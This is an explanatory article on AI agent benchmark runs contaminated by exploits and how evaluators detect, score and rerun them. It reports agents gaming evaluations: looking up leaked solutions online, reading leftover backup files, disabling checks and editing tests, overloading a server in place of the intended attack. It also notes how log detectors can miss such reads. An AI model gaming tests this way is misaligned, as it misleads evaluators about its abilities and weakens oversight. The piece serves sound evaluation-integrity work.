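# Rerunning AI agent evaluations after some runs exploited the benchmark

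## What a contaminated run is, and the incident used as an example

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal and a file editor. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that are scored automatically. For example, a coding benchmark may give the agent a faulty program and then run tests on the agent's repair. The harness is the software that sets up the files for a problem, runs the agent, logs its commands and their output, and scores what it leaves behind. A run is one attempt by one agent at one problem, from start to score.

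Sources use different terms. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, calls a run a "trial" and distinguishes the evaluation harness, which poses and scores the problems, from the agent harness, which lets the model use its tools. For contamination, "harness" should cover both, since an answer can leak through either.

The same agent often gets different results on the same problem. A model chooses its words partly at random, and a difference of a few words early on can lead the agent to take a different approach. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A setup's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Results still varied when the model's temperature was set to zero, which in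 theory removes the randomness. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of the setups in its experiments finished the task in some runs but not in others.

For this reason careful evaluators run each problem several times and average the scores. All the runs of one model, with one prompt, on one problem form a run group. A condition is one model with one prompt and one harness, taken over all the problems, and it usually gets one line in the published table. Its average score is the mean of its run groups' means. Suppose a problem has four bugs and the score is the share of them that the agent finds. If three runs find two, two and four bugs, they score 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and the run group's mean is 0.67. In a benchmark of 100 problems, that mean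 counts for one hundredth of the condition's average.

### Three things called contamination

Much of the literature uses "contamination" to refer to a problem with training data. If a benchmark's problems and answers were on the web when a developer collected training text, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as "increasingly contaminated" and recommends another one. The natural remedy for this kind of contamination is to change the problems. Rerunning the agent would not help, because every attempt uses the same trained model.

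An answer can also be available to the agent while it works. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination. The open internet is a common source, since many benchmarks and their solutions are public. CAISI also lists sources that don't require internet access, such as a project's version history or solution files that someone forgot to remove. In one of CAISI's own evaluations, agents found the solution to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file. This kind of leak can affect even a model that finished training before the benchmark was written, and closing the leak and rerunning the agent does help.

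Such leaks vary in how much they reveal. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching the web, distinguishes three levels. At the lowest level, the search results contain links that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. At the middle level, they include pages with the question's context, such as the article it is based on. These pages narrow the search without stating the answer. At the highest level, a page contains both the question and its answer, so the agent only has to copy the answer.

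The remaining sense concerns the scoring. An automatic scorer checks a proxy for what the evaluator wants, so an agent may pass the check without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman call this grader gaming. Their clearest case comes from a security benchmark on which agents had to attack a server through one particular vulnerability. Some agents instead overloaded the server until it stopped responding, and the scorer accepted that. Scores can also be wrong when no agent has exploited the scorer. Anthropic's guide mentions problems whose tests looked for a file in a location that the instructions never gave, so a competent agent could fail.

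A single benchmark can have all of these problems. On SWE-bench Verified, besides the contamination that OpenAI described, Hamin and Edelman found agents that looked up newer versions of the code where the bug was already fixed (at least 0.1% of logs) and agents that disabled a check to pass the tests (at least 0.2%). These rates are low, but opportunities for such exploits are widespread. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks with an automated tool and found 219 distinct flaws, which they sort into eight classes, including "answers shipped with the test".

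### Exploits, contaminated runs and flagged runs

An agent exploits a benchmark when it uses a leaked answer or a flaw in the test in a way the benchmark was not designed to allow. A contaminated run is one in which the agent did this. The definition excludes answers recalled from training and scoring faults that no agent used.

The definition does not depend on the agent's motives. *Background*, published with the CAISI findings by NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, argues that the evaluator's intent matters to the validity of a measurement, whether or not the model understood the rules. An agent that opens a stray file in good faith has still seen something the evaluator meant to hide.

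A run is contaminated if the agent read a leaked solution, even if it then failed the problem or would have solved it anyway. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), a paper on auditing how agents come by their successes, likewise distinguishes whether an answer was exposed from whether the score depends on that answer. An attempt that never reaches a leak or a working flaw does not contaminate a run. For example, CAISI saw agents edit test files, but the harness restored the files before scoring, so the edits had no effect. CAISI found such attempts far more often than successful cheating, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. Counting attempts would therefore give a much larger number than counting contaminated runs.

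Evaluators don't observe contamination directly. They check the logs with a detector, which may be a text search, a language model or a human reader. The runs it marks as contaminated are the flagged runs. A detector can flag an uncontaminated run or miss a contaminated one, so the flagged runs may not match the contaminated runs exactly. A mixed group is a run group with at least one flagged run and at least one unflagged run.

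Suppose that the third run in the invented run group above, the one that found all four bugs, had opened a file with the solution. Its lead over the other two runs might not come from the leak, because runs differ anyway, and it might have found two, three or all four bugs without the file. The effect of exploitation is the difference between what the run scored and what it would have scored without the exploit, and the log does not contain it. If the run would have scored 0.5 without the exploit, the group's mean should be 0.5 instead of 0.67, and the condition's average over 100 problems is about 0.17 percentage points too high. If it would have scored 1.0 anyway, the average needs no change. The evaluator wants to know the clean-harness score, which is the average the agent would get if the exploit were not available.

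### The leak in PBT-Bench

The evaluators on PBT-Bench had to deal with this problem, and they published the counts. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that should hold for every valid input and a tool generates random inputs to find one that breaks it. For example, decoding an encoded message should give back the original message. The benchmark has 100 problems drawn from 40 real Python libraries, into which Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs. Each bug makes the library's behavior contradict its documentation, while the library's existing tests still pass.

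The agent gets the library and its documentation and has to write tests that expose the planted bugs. It may read the source code, but according to PBT-Bench's website, *Benchmarking AI Agents on Property-Based Bug Discovery*, the bugs survive a ten-minute code review, so the agent has to work out from the documentation what the library should do. The harness counts a bug as found if at least one of the agent's tests fails with the bug present and passes after the harness removes it. The main score is recall, the share of a problem's bugs that the agent finds, averaged over problems.

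Jing and colleagues ran eight models under two prompts, making 16 conditions. One prompt left the method open, and the other told the model to use Hypothesis, the standard Python tool for property-based testing, and explained how. With three runs per problem, there were 1,600 run groups and 4,800 runs. The published averages range from 31.4% to 83.4%. Much of the paper's argument depends on how the same model's results differ between the two prompts. Using the Hypothesis prompt changed the average by anywhere from a gain of 24.5 points to a loss of 8.0. An exploit that helped one prompt more than the other could therefore distort the findings even if it barely changed the overall level of the scores.

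The leak came from the way the harness planted the bugs. It applied a small patch to the correct library for each bug, and the patching program occasionally left behind a backup copy of a file from before the change. An agent that found the backup could compare it with the current file to see where the bug was and what the correct code looked like, which it was supposed to infer from the documentation. The agent would still have to write a test that triggered the bug, and some of the bugs appear only for rare inputs or after a particular sequence of operations. On the three-level scale for web search, the backup would fall somewhere between context and explicit answer. Neither prompt, in the abridged form that the paper prints, mentions backup files, and the open-ended one tells the agent to inspect the library's source files, so an agent could have opened a backup without breaking any stated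 rule.

Jing and colleagues changed the harness so that it always deletes the backups. They then searched the logs of all 4,800 runs for commands that read a backup file and flagged 383 runs (8.0%). This rate is not comparable to CAISI's rates of a few tenths of a percent, because CAISI counted only runs that succeeded through cheating, while the PBT-Bench search flagged every run that appeared to read a backup, whether or not that helped the agent.

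They did not rerun only those 383. If any of the three runs in a group had a flag, they reran all three on the repaired harness. This came to 224 run groups and 672 runs, 14% of the total, in six of the eight models. The other 4,128 runs kept their scores. (The main text of the paper mentions only the 8.0%; the larger number is in an appendix.) The appendix also gives the number of mixed groups, 160, and from these figures one can work out how the flags were distributed:

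| Flagged runs in the group | Run groups | Flagged runs | Unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,376 | 0 | 4,128 |
| One | 129 | 129 | 258 |
| Two | 31 | 62 | 31 |
| All three | 64 | 192 | 0 |
| Total | 1,600 | 383 | 4,417 |

Of the 672 replaced runs, 289 had no flag. The flags were also heavily clustered. If 8% of runs had opened a backup independently of one another, about one group in the whole benchmark would have had three flagged runs, but 64 did. Some clustering is to be expected, since the harness left backups only occasionally and some models may explore the file system more than others. The clustering means that the leak affected particular problems and models much more than the overall 8.0% suggests.

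The way Jing and colleagues handled the leak raises three questions that other evaluators will also face. The first is how much to rerun: the 383 flagged runs, the 672 runs in the affected groups, whole conditions, or everything. The second is what to call the rerun. Jing and colleagues call it a "hygiene measure" and deny that it corrects inflated scores, and the two descriptions imply different claims about the numbers already published. The third is how well their evidence supports that denial. They compared exploited with clean runs inside the 160 mixed groups and found no significant difference in recall (p = 0.31), but it is unclear what this comparison can show about the effect of the leak.

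## Finding out which runs are affected

Auditors first have to decide which runs count as affected. On PBT-Bench, an agent could work in a folder that contained a backup file and never notice it. It could also see the file's name but leave it alone, open the file and learn nothing, base a test on it, or use it to find a bug it would otherwise have missed. Each of these involves closer contact with the exploit than the one before, and closer contact takes more evidence to establish.

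| Contact with the exploit | What the evaluator has to show |
|---|---|
| Reachable | The leak or flaw was present during the run |
| Sought | The agent took steps to find or trigger it |
| Seen | The leaked material reached the agent |
| Used | The exploit contributed to the work that the harness scored |
| Decisive | The run would have scored differently without it |

If the exploit is a leak, a run counts as contaminated once it reaches the grade "seen" or any later one. A flaw in the scorer gives the agent nothing to read, so in that case contamination starts at "used". A detailed enough log can show whether a run reached each grade except the last.

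The choice of grade can change the count severalfold within a single audit. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, and ran each model eight times on each task. Language models read all 2,912 runs, and people checked every finding that was counted. A run counted if the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the engineering, even if the attempt failed or the agent undid it. The audit found 38 such runs (1.3%). Only eight of them had earned any reward, which the evaluators then set to zero, and for three of those eight the reward was no better than the benchmark's baseline. The count excluded a further 11 runs that were borderline. The same audit could therefore support a figure of 5 runs (reward above the baseline), 8 (any reward), 38 (all counted attempts) or 49 (borderline runs included).

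### Three audits of Cybench

The differences between audits are much larger. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles in which the agent must recover a secret string from a vulnerable system or a set of files. Competitors have posted solutions to many of them online. At least three teams have looked for agents that found those solutions, and their headline figures range from 0.3% to 37.1%.

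CAISI searched logs that it had collected for other purposes. A tool built on language models picked out suspicious runs, and people confirmed each reported success. CAISI found four runs in which the agent solved a puzzle using an answer from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Hamin and Edelman say these make up 0.3% of the Cybench logs and call the figure a lower bound.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the 23 medium-difficulty puzzles. Each model attempted each puzzle once under each of three prompts: one with no rule about cheating, one that forbade looking up the answer, and one that also threatened automatic failure. They audited all 1,518 runs but left 23 out of the analysis because one model had mostly stopped without acting. Without a rule against cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 runs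 (41.5%), and 78 of those passes (37.1%) showed signs of cheating. Counting those 78 as failures lowers the pass rate to 26.1%. Another 89 runs showed signs of cheating but failed, so 33.0% of the 506 runs showed signs of cheating in total.

*Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of several benchmarks by Stein, Brown and colleagues, falls between these two in size. On Cybench, according to Kouremetis and colleagues, it examined only successful runs and found that 16 of 464 (3.4%), from four models, had relied on public solutions or overwritten tests.

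Part of the gap comes from what each group counted as cheating. CAISI counted puzzles that agents solved using an answer found online. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any web search that named the competition or asked for a solution, whether or not the agent found one. Their 78 "cheated" passes may therefore include runs that never saw an answer, and the 37.1% is not strictly a share of contaminated runs. CAISI's Cybench prompt had no rule against looking up solutions, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, so Kouremetis and colleagues' suggestion that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating does not explain the difference from CAISI. The tools differed too, since Dreadnode's agents had a web search tool, while the agents that CAISI caught had fetched pages with general programming tools. Many of Dreadnode's models were also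 newer. Neither group applied the other's criterion to its own runs, so the contribution of each factor is unknown.

Many of the cheated passes were probably on puzzles that the model could have solved without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues call the 15-point gap between 41.5% and 26.1% "attributable entirely to cheating", but that assumes the models would have failed every one of those puzzles. In their own results, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 puzzles without a rule, only eight of them cleanly. It passed 20 under the prompt that forbade looking up answers and 14 under the threatening prompt, all cleanly. With one run per puzzle, chance alone can move a model's total by about four, but both totals exceed eight by more than that. Across the models, clean passes rose from 26.1% to 36.0% under the plain rule and 34.4% under the threat. The clean-harness score is therefore likely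 to be closer to 35% than to 26%, unless the added instructions also made the models work harder.

### What each kind of detector misses

Text search works well when the leaked file has a recognizable name. Jing and colleagues searched the saved conversation logs for five kinds of action on a backup file: comparing it with another file, printing it, searching inside it, opening it from Python, and viewing it in the agent's file editor. The search takes little effort, anyone with the logs can repeat it, and it treats every run the same way regardless of how many bugs the run found. It looks for runs that fit the grade "seen", which is the right grade for a leak.

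A text search can miss contaminated runs because an agent can read a file in more ways than a list of patterns covers. An agent might copy the backup under another name and read the copy, or search the whole source folder with a command that prints lines from the backup without naming it. A pattern can also match a command that failed and returned nothing. Jing and colleagues give no error rate for their patterns, so the true number of contaminated runs could be above or below 383. Text searches are also less useful for exploits without a fixed name, such as a test that accepts the wrong behavior, because there is little specific text to match.

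A suspiciously high score is also easy to check for, but it is a poor way to detect cheating. It misses every contaminated run that failed, including 89 of the 167 runs in which Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating and 30 of the 38 in OWE-Bench. It also cannot distinguish honest from dishonest success. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. An agent that built a program to match the records received full marks, and so did one that downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format.

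Scores are better evidence of exploits on tasks that can't be passed honestly. According to NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks for this purpose. On ordinary problems, an odd pattern of scores is at most a reason to read the logs. Cole and colleagues compared scores on example cases that agents could see with scores on hidden cases. Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, 35 points, and the highest rate of exploit attempts, 5.3% of its runs. But the other models they compared had gaps of 10 to 22 points with few or no exploit attempts. Those gaps arose mostly because the models' work fitted the examples too closely.

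Confirmed exploits are a better guide to where to look. CAISI found that several models had exploited the same few problems on CVE-Bench, the security benchmark on which some agents overloaded the server. Once an evaluator confirms an exploit on a problem, it makes sense to read every other run on that problem, including the failed ones.

Language models can review transcripts for exploits that nobody has listed in advance. CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for example, every internet search, then narrow the criteria as people checked the results. The reviewers were much more reliable when they had the intended solution for comparison, and combining several reviewers reduced the effect of individual mistakes. The clearer task rules that CAISI wrote after the audit also reduced false flags.

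Such reviewers have trouble with long transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge and inspected several hundred runs by hand to find its errors. It tended to overlook cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and their average run had about 111. Reading only the beginning and end of a transcript would not help. In 456 runs that Zheng and colleagues had people label, the median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success came at 76%, after much legitimate work.

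Kouremetis and colleagues therefore added a broad text search, had the judge recheck anything that only the search had found, and sent the remaining disagreements to a person. The text search alone would have produced many false flags, because a command that reads a secret file can be a legitimate part of an attack on the puzzle's server. If neither the judge nor the search found anything, the run counted as clean without further review, so an exploit that both missed would usually have gone undetected.

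File and network logs recorded outside the agent's control can show what a transcript leaves out, such as which files were visible to the agent and what input the scorer used. BenchShield combines these logs with language models to interpret the files and downloads. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs with known labels, of which 60 were replays of real exploits and 84 were honest. It classified 126 of them, 121 correctly, for a reported accuracy of 96% on the classified runs. It left the other 18 unclassified, mostly because evidence was missing or contradictory.

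For choosing which runs to replace, the treatment of abstentions matters more than the 96%. BenchShield flagged 50 of the 60 exploit runs, or 83%. Treating abstentions as flags raises that to 58, but 13 of the 84 honest runs are then flagged too. This is a good trade if flagged runs are rerun, since a false flag only uses extra computing time, but a bad one if they are scored zero.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the result. It was right 36% of the time, while a detector that always answered "no exploit" would have been right on 58% of the 144 runs. The low accuracy therefore probably reflects the faults of that particular detector more than the limits of reading transcripts. It was also impossible to tell from the task files alone what the agent had done on these tasks.

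Logs of this kind also have gaps. BenchShield reconstructs the agent's file and network actions from its recorded tool calls, which miss some direct network connections. More importantly, logging has to be set up before the run. An evaluator who discovers a leak afterwards usually has only transcripts and scores.

### Checking the unflagged runs

CAISI, Cole and colleagues, and Kouremetis and colleagues all had people check cases that their tools had flagged. This removes false flags but does not find runs the tools missed. To estimate how many were missed, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged runs in full.

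The sample has to be fairly large. If 100 randomly chosen unflagged runs are all clean, up to 3% of all unflagged runs could still be contaminated, at 95% confidence. (If the share were 3%, the chance of drawing 100 clean runs would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%.) PBT-Bench had 4,417 unflagged runs, so 3% would mean about 130 missed runs in addition to the 383 flagged ones. The detector might then have caught only three quarters of the contaminated runs. If 300 sampled runs are all clean, the limit falls to 1%, or about 44 missed runs, and the catch rate would be at least about 90% if all the flags were correct.

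### Hiding the result from the reviewer

A reviewer who knows that a run passed may search it more carefully, or be more likely to judge an ambiguous command to be an exploit, than if the run had failed. The flagged runs will then include too many high scores, and the exploit will seem to have raised scores even if it had no effect on them.

Suppose an exploit had no effect on the scores of 100 contaminated runs, half of which scored 1.0 and half 0.5. They average 0.75, as do comparable clean runs. A reviewer who sees the scores flags 45 of the high-scoring runs but only 30 of the others. The 75 flagged runs average 0.80, so the exploit appears to raise scores by 0.05. The 25 missed runs average 0.60 and are counted as clean, which lowers the clean average and widens the false gap. An audit that examines only successful runs is an extreme case, because it cannot flag any failures.

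CAISI told its reviewer models whether each run had succeeded, because they had trouble working this out from the transcript. That was reasonable for CAISI's purpose of counting successes obtained by cheating. If an audit will decide which runs to replace, or supply data for comparing exploited and clean runs, it is better to withhold the score while the reviewer judges whether the agent sought, saw or used the exploit, and to have a program add the scores afterwards. The reviewer can still see the intended solution, which CAISI found helpful.

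Cole and colleagues show that blinding is practical, although they used it for other questions. In their study of whether agents' design programs checked their own output, the classifiers were not given the model's name, the score or the hypothesis, and spot-checks agreed with them in 33 of 36 cases. They do not describe their exploit audit as blind. Blinding will often be incomplete, since a transcript may show the agent's own tests passing, but hiding the official score and the model's name takes very little effort. A fixed text search like the one on PBT-Bench does not need blinding, provided that nobody adjusts the patterns after looking at the scores.

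### What missed runs do to a rerun

Rerunning whole groups, as on PBT-Bench, partly protects against a weak detector, because flagging one run also replaces any contaminated runs the detector missed in the same group. If the detector catches 80% of contaminated runs, it misses a group with one contaminated run 20% of the time. It misses a group with two only 4% of the time, if the misses are independent.

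| Share of contaminated runs caught | Group with one escapes | Group with two escapes | Group with three escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

If the invented benchmark has 100 problems, each with a group of three runs, and 20 groups contain one contaminated run while five contain three, then 35 runs are contaminated. At a catch rate of 80%, replacing only the flagged runs leaves about seven contaminated runs in the results, while replacing every group that contains a flagged run leaves about four. If each of those four scored 1.0 where it would otherwise have scored 0.5, the condition's average is still about 0.7 percentage points too high. At a catch rate of 50%, replacing whole groups leaves about twelve contaminated runs, and the same score inflation makes the average about two percentage points too high.

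The counts published in PBT-Bench allow a rough check of its detector. If the detector caught 80% of contaminated runs and its misses were independent, a group with three contaminated runs would have all three flagged 51% of the time and exactly two flagged 38% of the time. PBT-Bench reports 64 groups with three flags, so we would expect at least 48 groups with two flags, but it reports only 31. Ignoring false flags and chance, the catch rate would have to be at least about 86% to fit these counts.

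This is reassuring only if the misses are independent, and they may well not be. A model that habitually reads files with a command outside the five patterns would go unflagged in all three runs, and its groups would look clean in the published counts. The group rule cannot catch these runs because it needs at least one flag.

A weaker detector strengthens the case for a rerun that does not depend on it. One way is to use the lowest grade of contact and rerun every problem where the exploit was reachable. On PBT-Bench, an evaluator could set up each problem again with the old harness, without running any agent, and list the problems where a backup file remained. If the patching program leaves the same files each time, rerunning every group on those problems would replace every run that could have read a backup, whatever command it used. If the evaluator cannot list the affected problems,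 as when answers are scattered across the open internet, the way to avoid relying on detection is to rerun whole conditions.

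## Choosing between keeping, zeroing, dropping, regrading and rerunning

An evaluator with a list of flagged runs has five options: keep their scores, set them to zero, drop the runs from the average, regrade the saved work with a corrected scorer, or rerun the agent on a repaired harness. None of these is wrong in itself, but the resulting averages measure different things and can differ widely for the same set of runs.

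### One condition, four averages

In a hypothetical condition, a share p = 0.3 of the runs exploited the benchmark, and the detector flagged exactly those runs. These contaminated runs scored c = 0.9 on average, but would have averaged b = 0.4 without the exploit. The other runs averaged a = 0.7. The evaluator can calculate p, a and c from the logs and scores, but not b, because it describes runs that never took place.

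The clean-harness score weights the two sorts of run by how common they are:

(1 − p)a + pb = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61

This assumes that the availability of the exploit did not affect the runs that did not use it. That would be false if, for example, an agent wasted half its time looking for a leak.

Keeping every score replaces b with c and gives 0.49 + 0.27 = 0.76, which exceeds the clean-harness score by p(c − b) = 0.15. This difference is the effect of availability, the change in the condition's average from leaving the exploit open. It is much smaller than the effect of exploitation, which averages 0.5 per contaminated run, because most runs did not use the exploit.

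Zeroing gives (1 − p)a = 0.49, which underestimates the clean-harness score by pb = 0.12, the credit that the contaminated runs would have earned without the exploit. Dropping gives a = 0.70, which overestimates it by p(a − b) = 0.09. Rerunning the whole condition on a repaired harness gives 0.61, apart from random variation, because an agent that would have used the exploit now has to attempt the task without it.

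| Treatment | Formula | Average | What the average measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | (1 − p)a + pc | 0.76 | Score with the exploit open |
| Zero | (1 − p)a | 0.49 | Score earned honestly while the exploit was open |
| Drop | a | 0.70 | Score of the runs that did not exploit |
| Full rerun | (1 − p)a + pb | 0.61 | Score with the exploit closed |

The choice can change how models rank. Suppose another model never exploits the benchmark and scores 0.65. The model in the table ranks above it if the evaluator keeps or drops the contaminated runs, and below it if the evaluator zeroes or reruns them.

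Keeping and zeroing are also useful to an evaluator who wants the clean-harness score but can't afford a rerun. If the exploit never lowers a score, b must lie somewhere between 0 and c, so the clean-harness score must lie between 0.49 and 0.76. The width of that interval is pc, which is simply the number of points that the contaminated runs contributed to the average. Anyone with the scores and the flags can calculate it in a minute. If every value in the interval would lead to the same decision, there is little reason to pay for a rerun. (The upper limit fails if the exploit hurt some runs, for example by leading the agent to copy a solution that didn't work.)

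### Which question to ask

Drug trials face a similar problem when an event partway through affects a patient's results. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* gives the example of a pain treatment trial whose protocol forbids extra painkillers. Some patients take them anyway, so their pain ratings reflect both drugs.

The *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), from ICH, the international council that harmonizes technical requirements for medicines, is the standard guidance on intercurrent events. These are events after the start of treatment that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. A trial's estimand, which is a precise description of the effect the trial sets out to estimate, has to state how the trial will handle them. ICH lists five strategies for doing this, and they carry over fairly well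 to contaminated runs.

| ICH strategy | In the pain trial | In an agent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use every rating as it stands | Keep |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the rating without the extra painkiller | Rerun with the exploit closed |
| Composite | Give the patient the worst rating | Zero |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not take the painkiller | Drop, as a rough approximation |
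| While on treatment | Use ratings up to the first extra painkiller | Score the work saved before the exploit |

Zhang (2026) had already applied ICH's scheme to agent runs in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills for agents. Zhang's intercurrent events include an agent loading a skill but ignoring it, and a run using up its budget. Zhang doesn't list exploits, but they fit the definition.

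ICH insists on defining the question first and then choosing the data and analysis to fit it. An evaluator who discovers a leak after publication can't follow this order fully, but can still choose a treatment before calculating how each option would change the scores. ICH also allows different strategies for different events in one trial. Similarly, an evaluator could zero the runs where the agent tampered with a scorer and rerun those where it found a leaked file by accident.

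Keeping the scores is right if the exploit would also be available when people use the agent. *The estimands framework*, a primer on the ICH addendum, sets the same condition for the treatment policy strategy: the event should occur in routine practice as well as in the study. A programmer may well look up a newer version of the code in which a bug is already fixed. If the evaluator wants to measure how well an agent fixes bugs with internet access, a run that does this is a fair success. The PBT-Bench backups don't meet this condition, because a project with an undiscovered bug has no bug-free copy of the file. With the treatment policy strategy, ICH suggests also reporting how many patients took the additional medication. The equivalent for a benchmark is to report the share of contaminated runs next to the score.

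Zeroing is right if the evaluator wants to count honest success. In the invented condition, the agent's zeroed score of 0.49 measures how much of its work is usable to a customer who would discard anything that relied on an exploit. That score comes from a harness with the exploit open, and the same agent would score 0.61 on a repaired harness. Because a zeroed score reflects both ability and the temptation to cheat, two zeroed scores are comparable only if the agents had the same opportunities to cheat and the same instructions about it.

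ICH reserves the composite strategy for events that are informative about the patient's outcome, such as stopping a drug because of its side effects. Overloading a server instead of attacking it through the specified vulnerability is similarly informative, because the agent did not do the task. Opening a stray backup file is much less informative, particularly on PBT-Bench, where no stated rule forbade it.

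The hypothetical strategy comes closest to what most readers take a benchmark score to mean, namely how well the agent does when it has to solve the problems. ICH asks trial designers to specify the hypothetical scenario, because a phrase like "if the patient does not take additional medication" could describe a patient who can't get the medication or one who doesn't need it. Benchmarks have a similar ambiguity, since an evaluator can delete the leaked file or leave it in place and forbid the agent to open it. A new prohibition changes the prompt, which may affect the agent's work in other ways, and some agents will ignore it. Deleting the file changes less and is the better choice where possible.

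The while-on-treatment strategy has no counterpart among the usual options. To apply it, the harness would have to save the agent's files at intervals and score the last version from before the exploit. This score would usually understate the agent's ability, because the agent loses the rest of its working time.

### Why dropping flatters the agent

Dropping the contaminated runs counts them as neither successes nor failures, but it gives the clean-harness score only if a = b, meaning that the runs that exploited the benchmark would otherwise have done as well as the rest. There is good reason to expect that they would have done worse.

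*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted exploits in text-based games so that software could detect every use with certainty. In one experiment, five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, ten times per combination. Each game had a bug in its source code and came with a file containing the solution. For most models and games, the share of runs that used an exploit rose steadily with difficulty. If agents resort to exploits on problems they find hard, dropping the runs that used them leaves an easier set of problems.

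Roth and colleagues nevertheless measure honest ability by the dropped average. Their "hack-free win rate" is the share of games won among those without an exploit. On the games with a planted solution file, this rate is 74% for o3 and 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But o3 used the file in 29.1% of its three-game sessions, and Sonnet 4.6 in only 1.8%. Sonnet 4.6's rate therefore covers nearly all its games, while o3's excludes many, probably including some of the hardest. The two models may differ in honest ability despite their similar rates. Roth and colleagues report the exploitation rate beside the hack-free win rate, so readers can at least see this problem.

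ICH makes the same point about patients. It distinguishes patients who would stop a treatment if assigned to it from patients who did stop the treatment they received. Comparing patients who stopped one drug with patients who stopped another mixes the effects of the drugs with differences between the patients. A principal stratum is a fixed set of patients, defined by what each of them would do, whereas the set of unflagged runs depends on what each agent did. Which runs are contaminated can also depend on luck within a run. Zhang gives the example of an agent that turns to a tool more often after an early mistake, and an agent might turn to a leaked file for the same reason. The contaminated runs would then be ones that were already going worse than average, even among runs on the same problem.

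How the evaluator drops the runs also matters. Suppose the invented benchmark has 100 problems with three runs each. On the 50 easy problems, no run exploits the benchmark and the average score is 0.82. On the 50 hard problems, 60% of runs exploit the benchmark, and runs would average 0.40 without the exploit. These figures give the same values as above, with p = 0.3, a = 0.70, b = 0.40 and a clean-harness score of 0.61.

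Pooling all the remaining runs gives an average of 0.70. If the evaluator instead averages the remaining runs within each problem and then averages the problems, each hard problem keeps its full weight as long as it has a run left. But about 22% of the hard problems (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), or about 11, will have no runs left, and without them the average is about 0.64. This is closer to 0.61 but still too high, and it would be higher still if bad luck within a run also led agents to use the exploit. On PBT-Bench, dropping the flagged runs would have left 64 run groups with no runs.

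### Two rules in one changelog

Anthropic used both zeroing and rerunning to correct Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers take persistent web searching to find. After release, Anthropic ran an improved cheating detector over the model's BrowseComp transcripts and found answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, lists both corrections in its changelog under March 6, 2026.

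For the single-agent version, the detector found three more such answers. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent version, in which one agent delegates research to others, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

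Each score therefore fell by three questions, or 0.24 points, but for different reasons. Three answers in the single-agent score lost credit because of how the agent found them, while three in the multi-agent score lost credit because the agent failed to find them again without the leak. If Anthropic had zeroed all 11, the multi-agent score would have been 1,088 out of 1,266, or 85.9%.

The mixture affects the comparison between the two versions. The multi-agent version's published lead is 2.8 points both before and after the corrections. Zeroing on both sides would reduce it to 2.2 points. Rerunning on both sides would put it between 2.6 and 2.8, depending on how many of the three single-agent answers were correct again. The multi-agent version stays ahead in every case, but a fifth of its lead depends on a choice that the changelog doesn't explain. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent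 setup, so the chart of single-agent scores at different computing budgets combines results from the old and new detectors.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports the same two rules on the same date. Anthropic zeroed nine single-agent answers, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. It reran 11 multi-agent answers, of which five stayed correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. That drop equals seven questions, although only six of the reruns failed. Across the two models, 13 of the 22 rerun answers were correct again without the leak, so zeroing all 22 would have removed credit for questions the models answered correctly without it.

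These reruns are also biased, because they could lower the score but not raise it. Anthropic reran only answers that had counted as correct. A run that read a leaked page and still answered wrongly got no second attempt, although it might have succeeded without reading the page.

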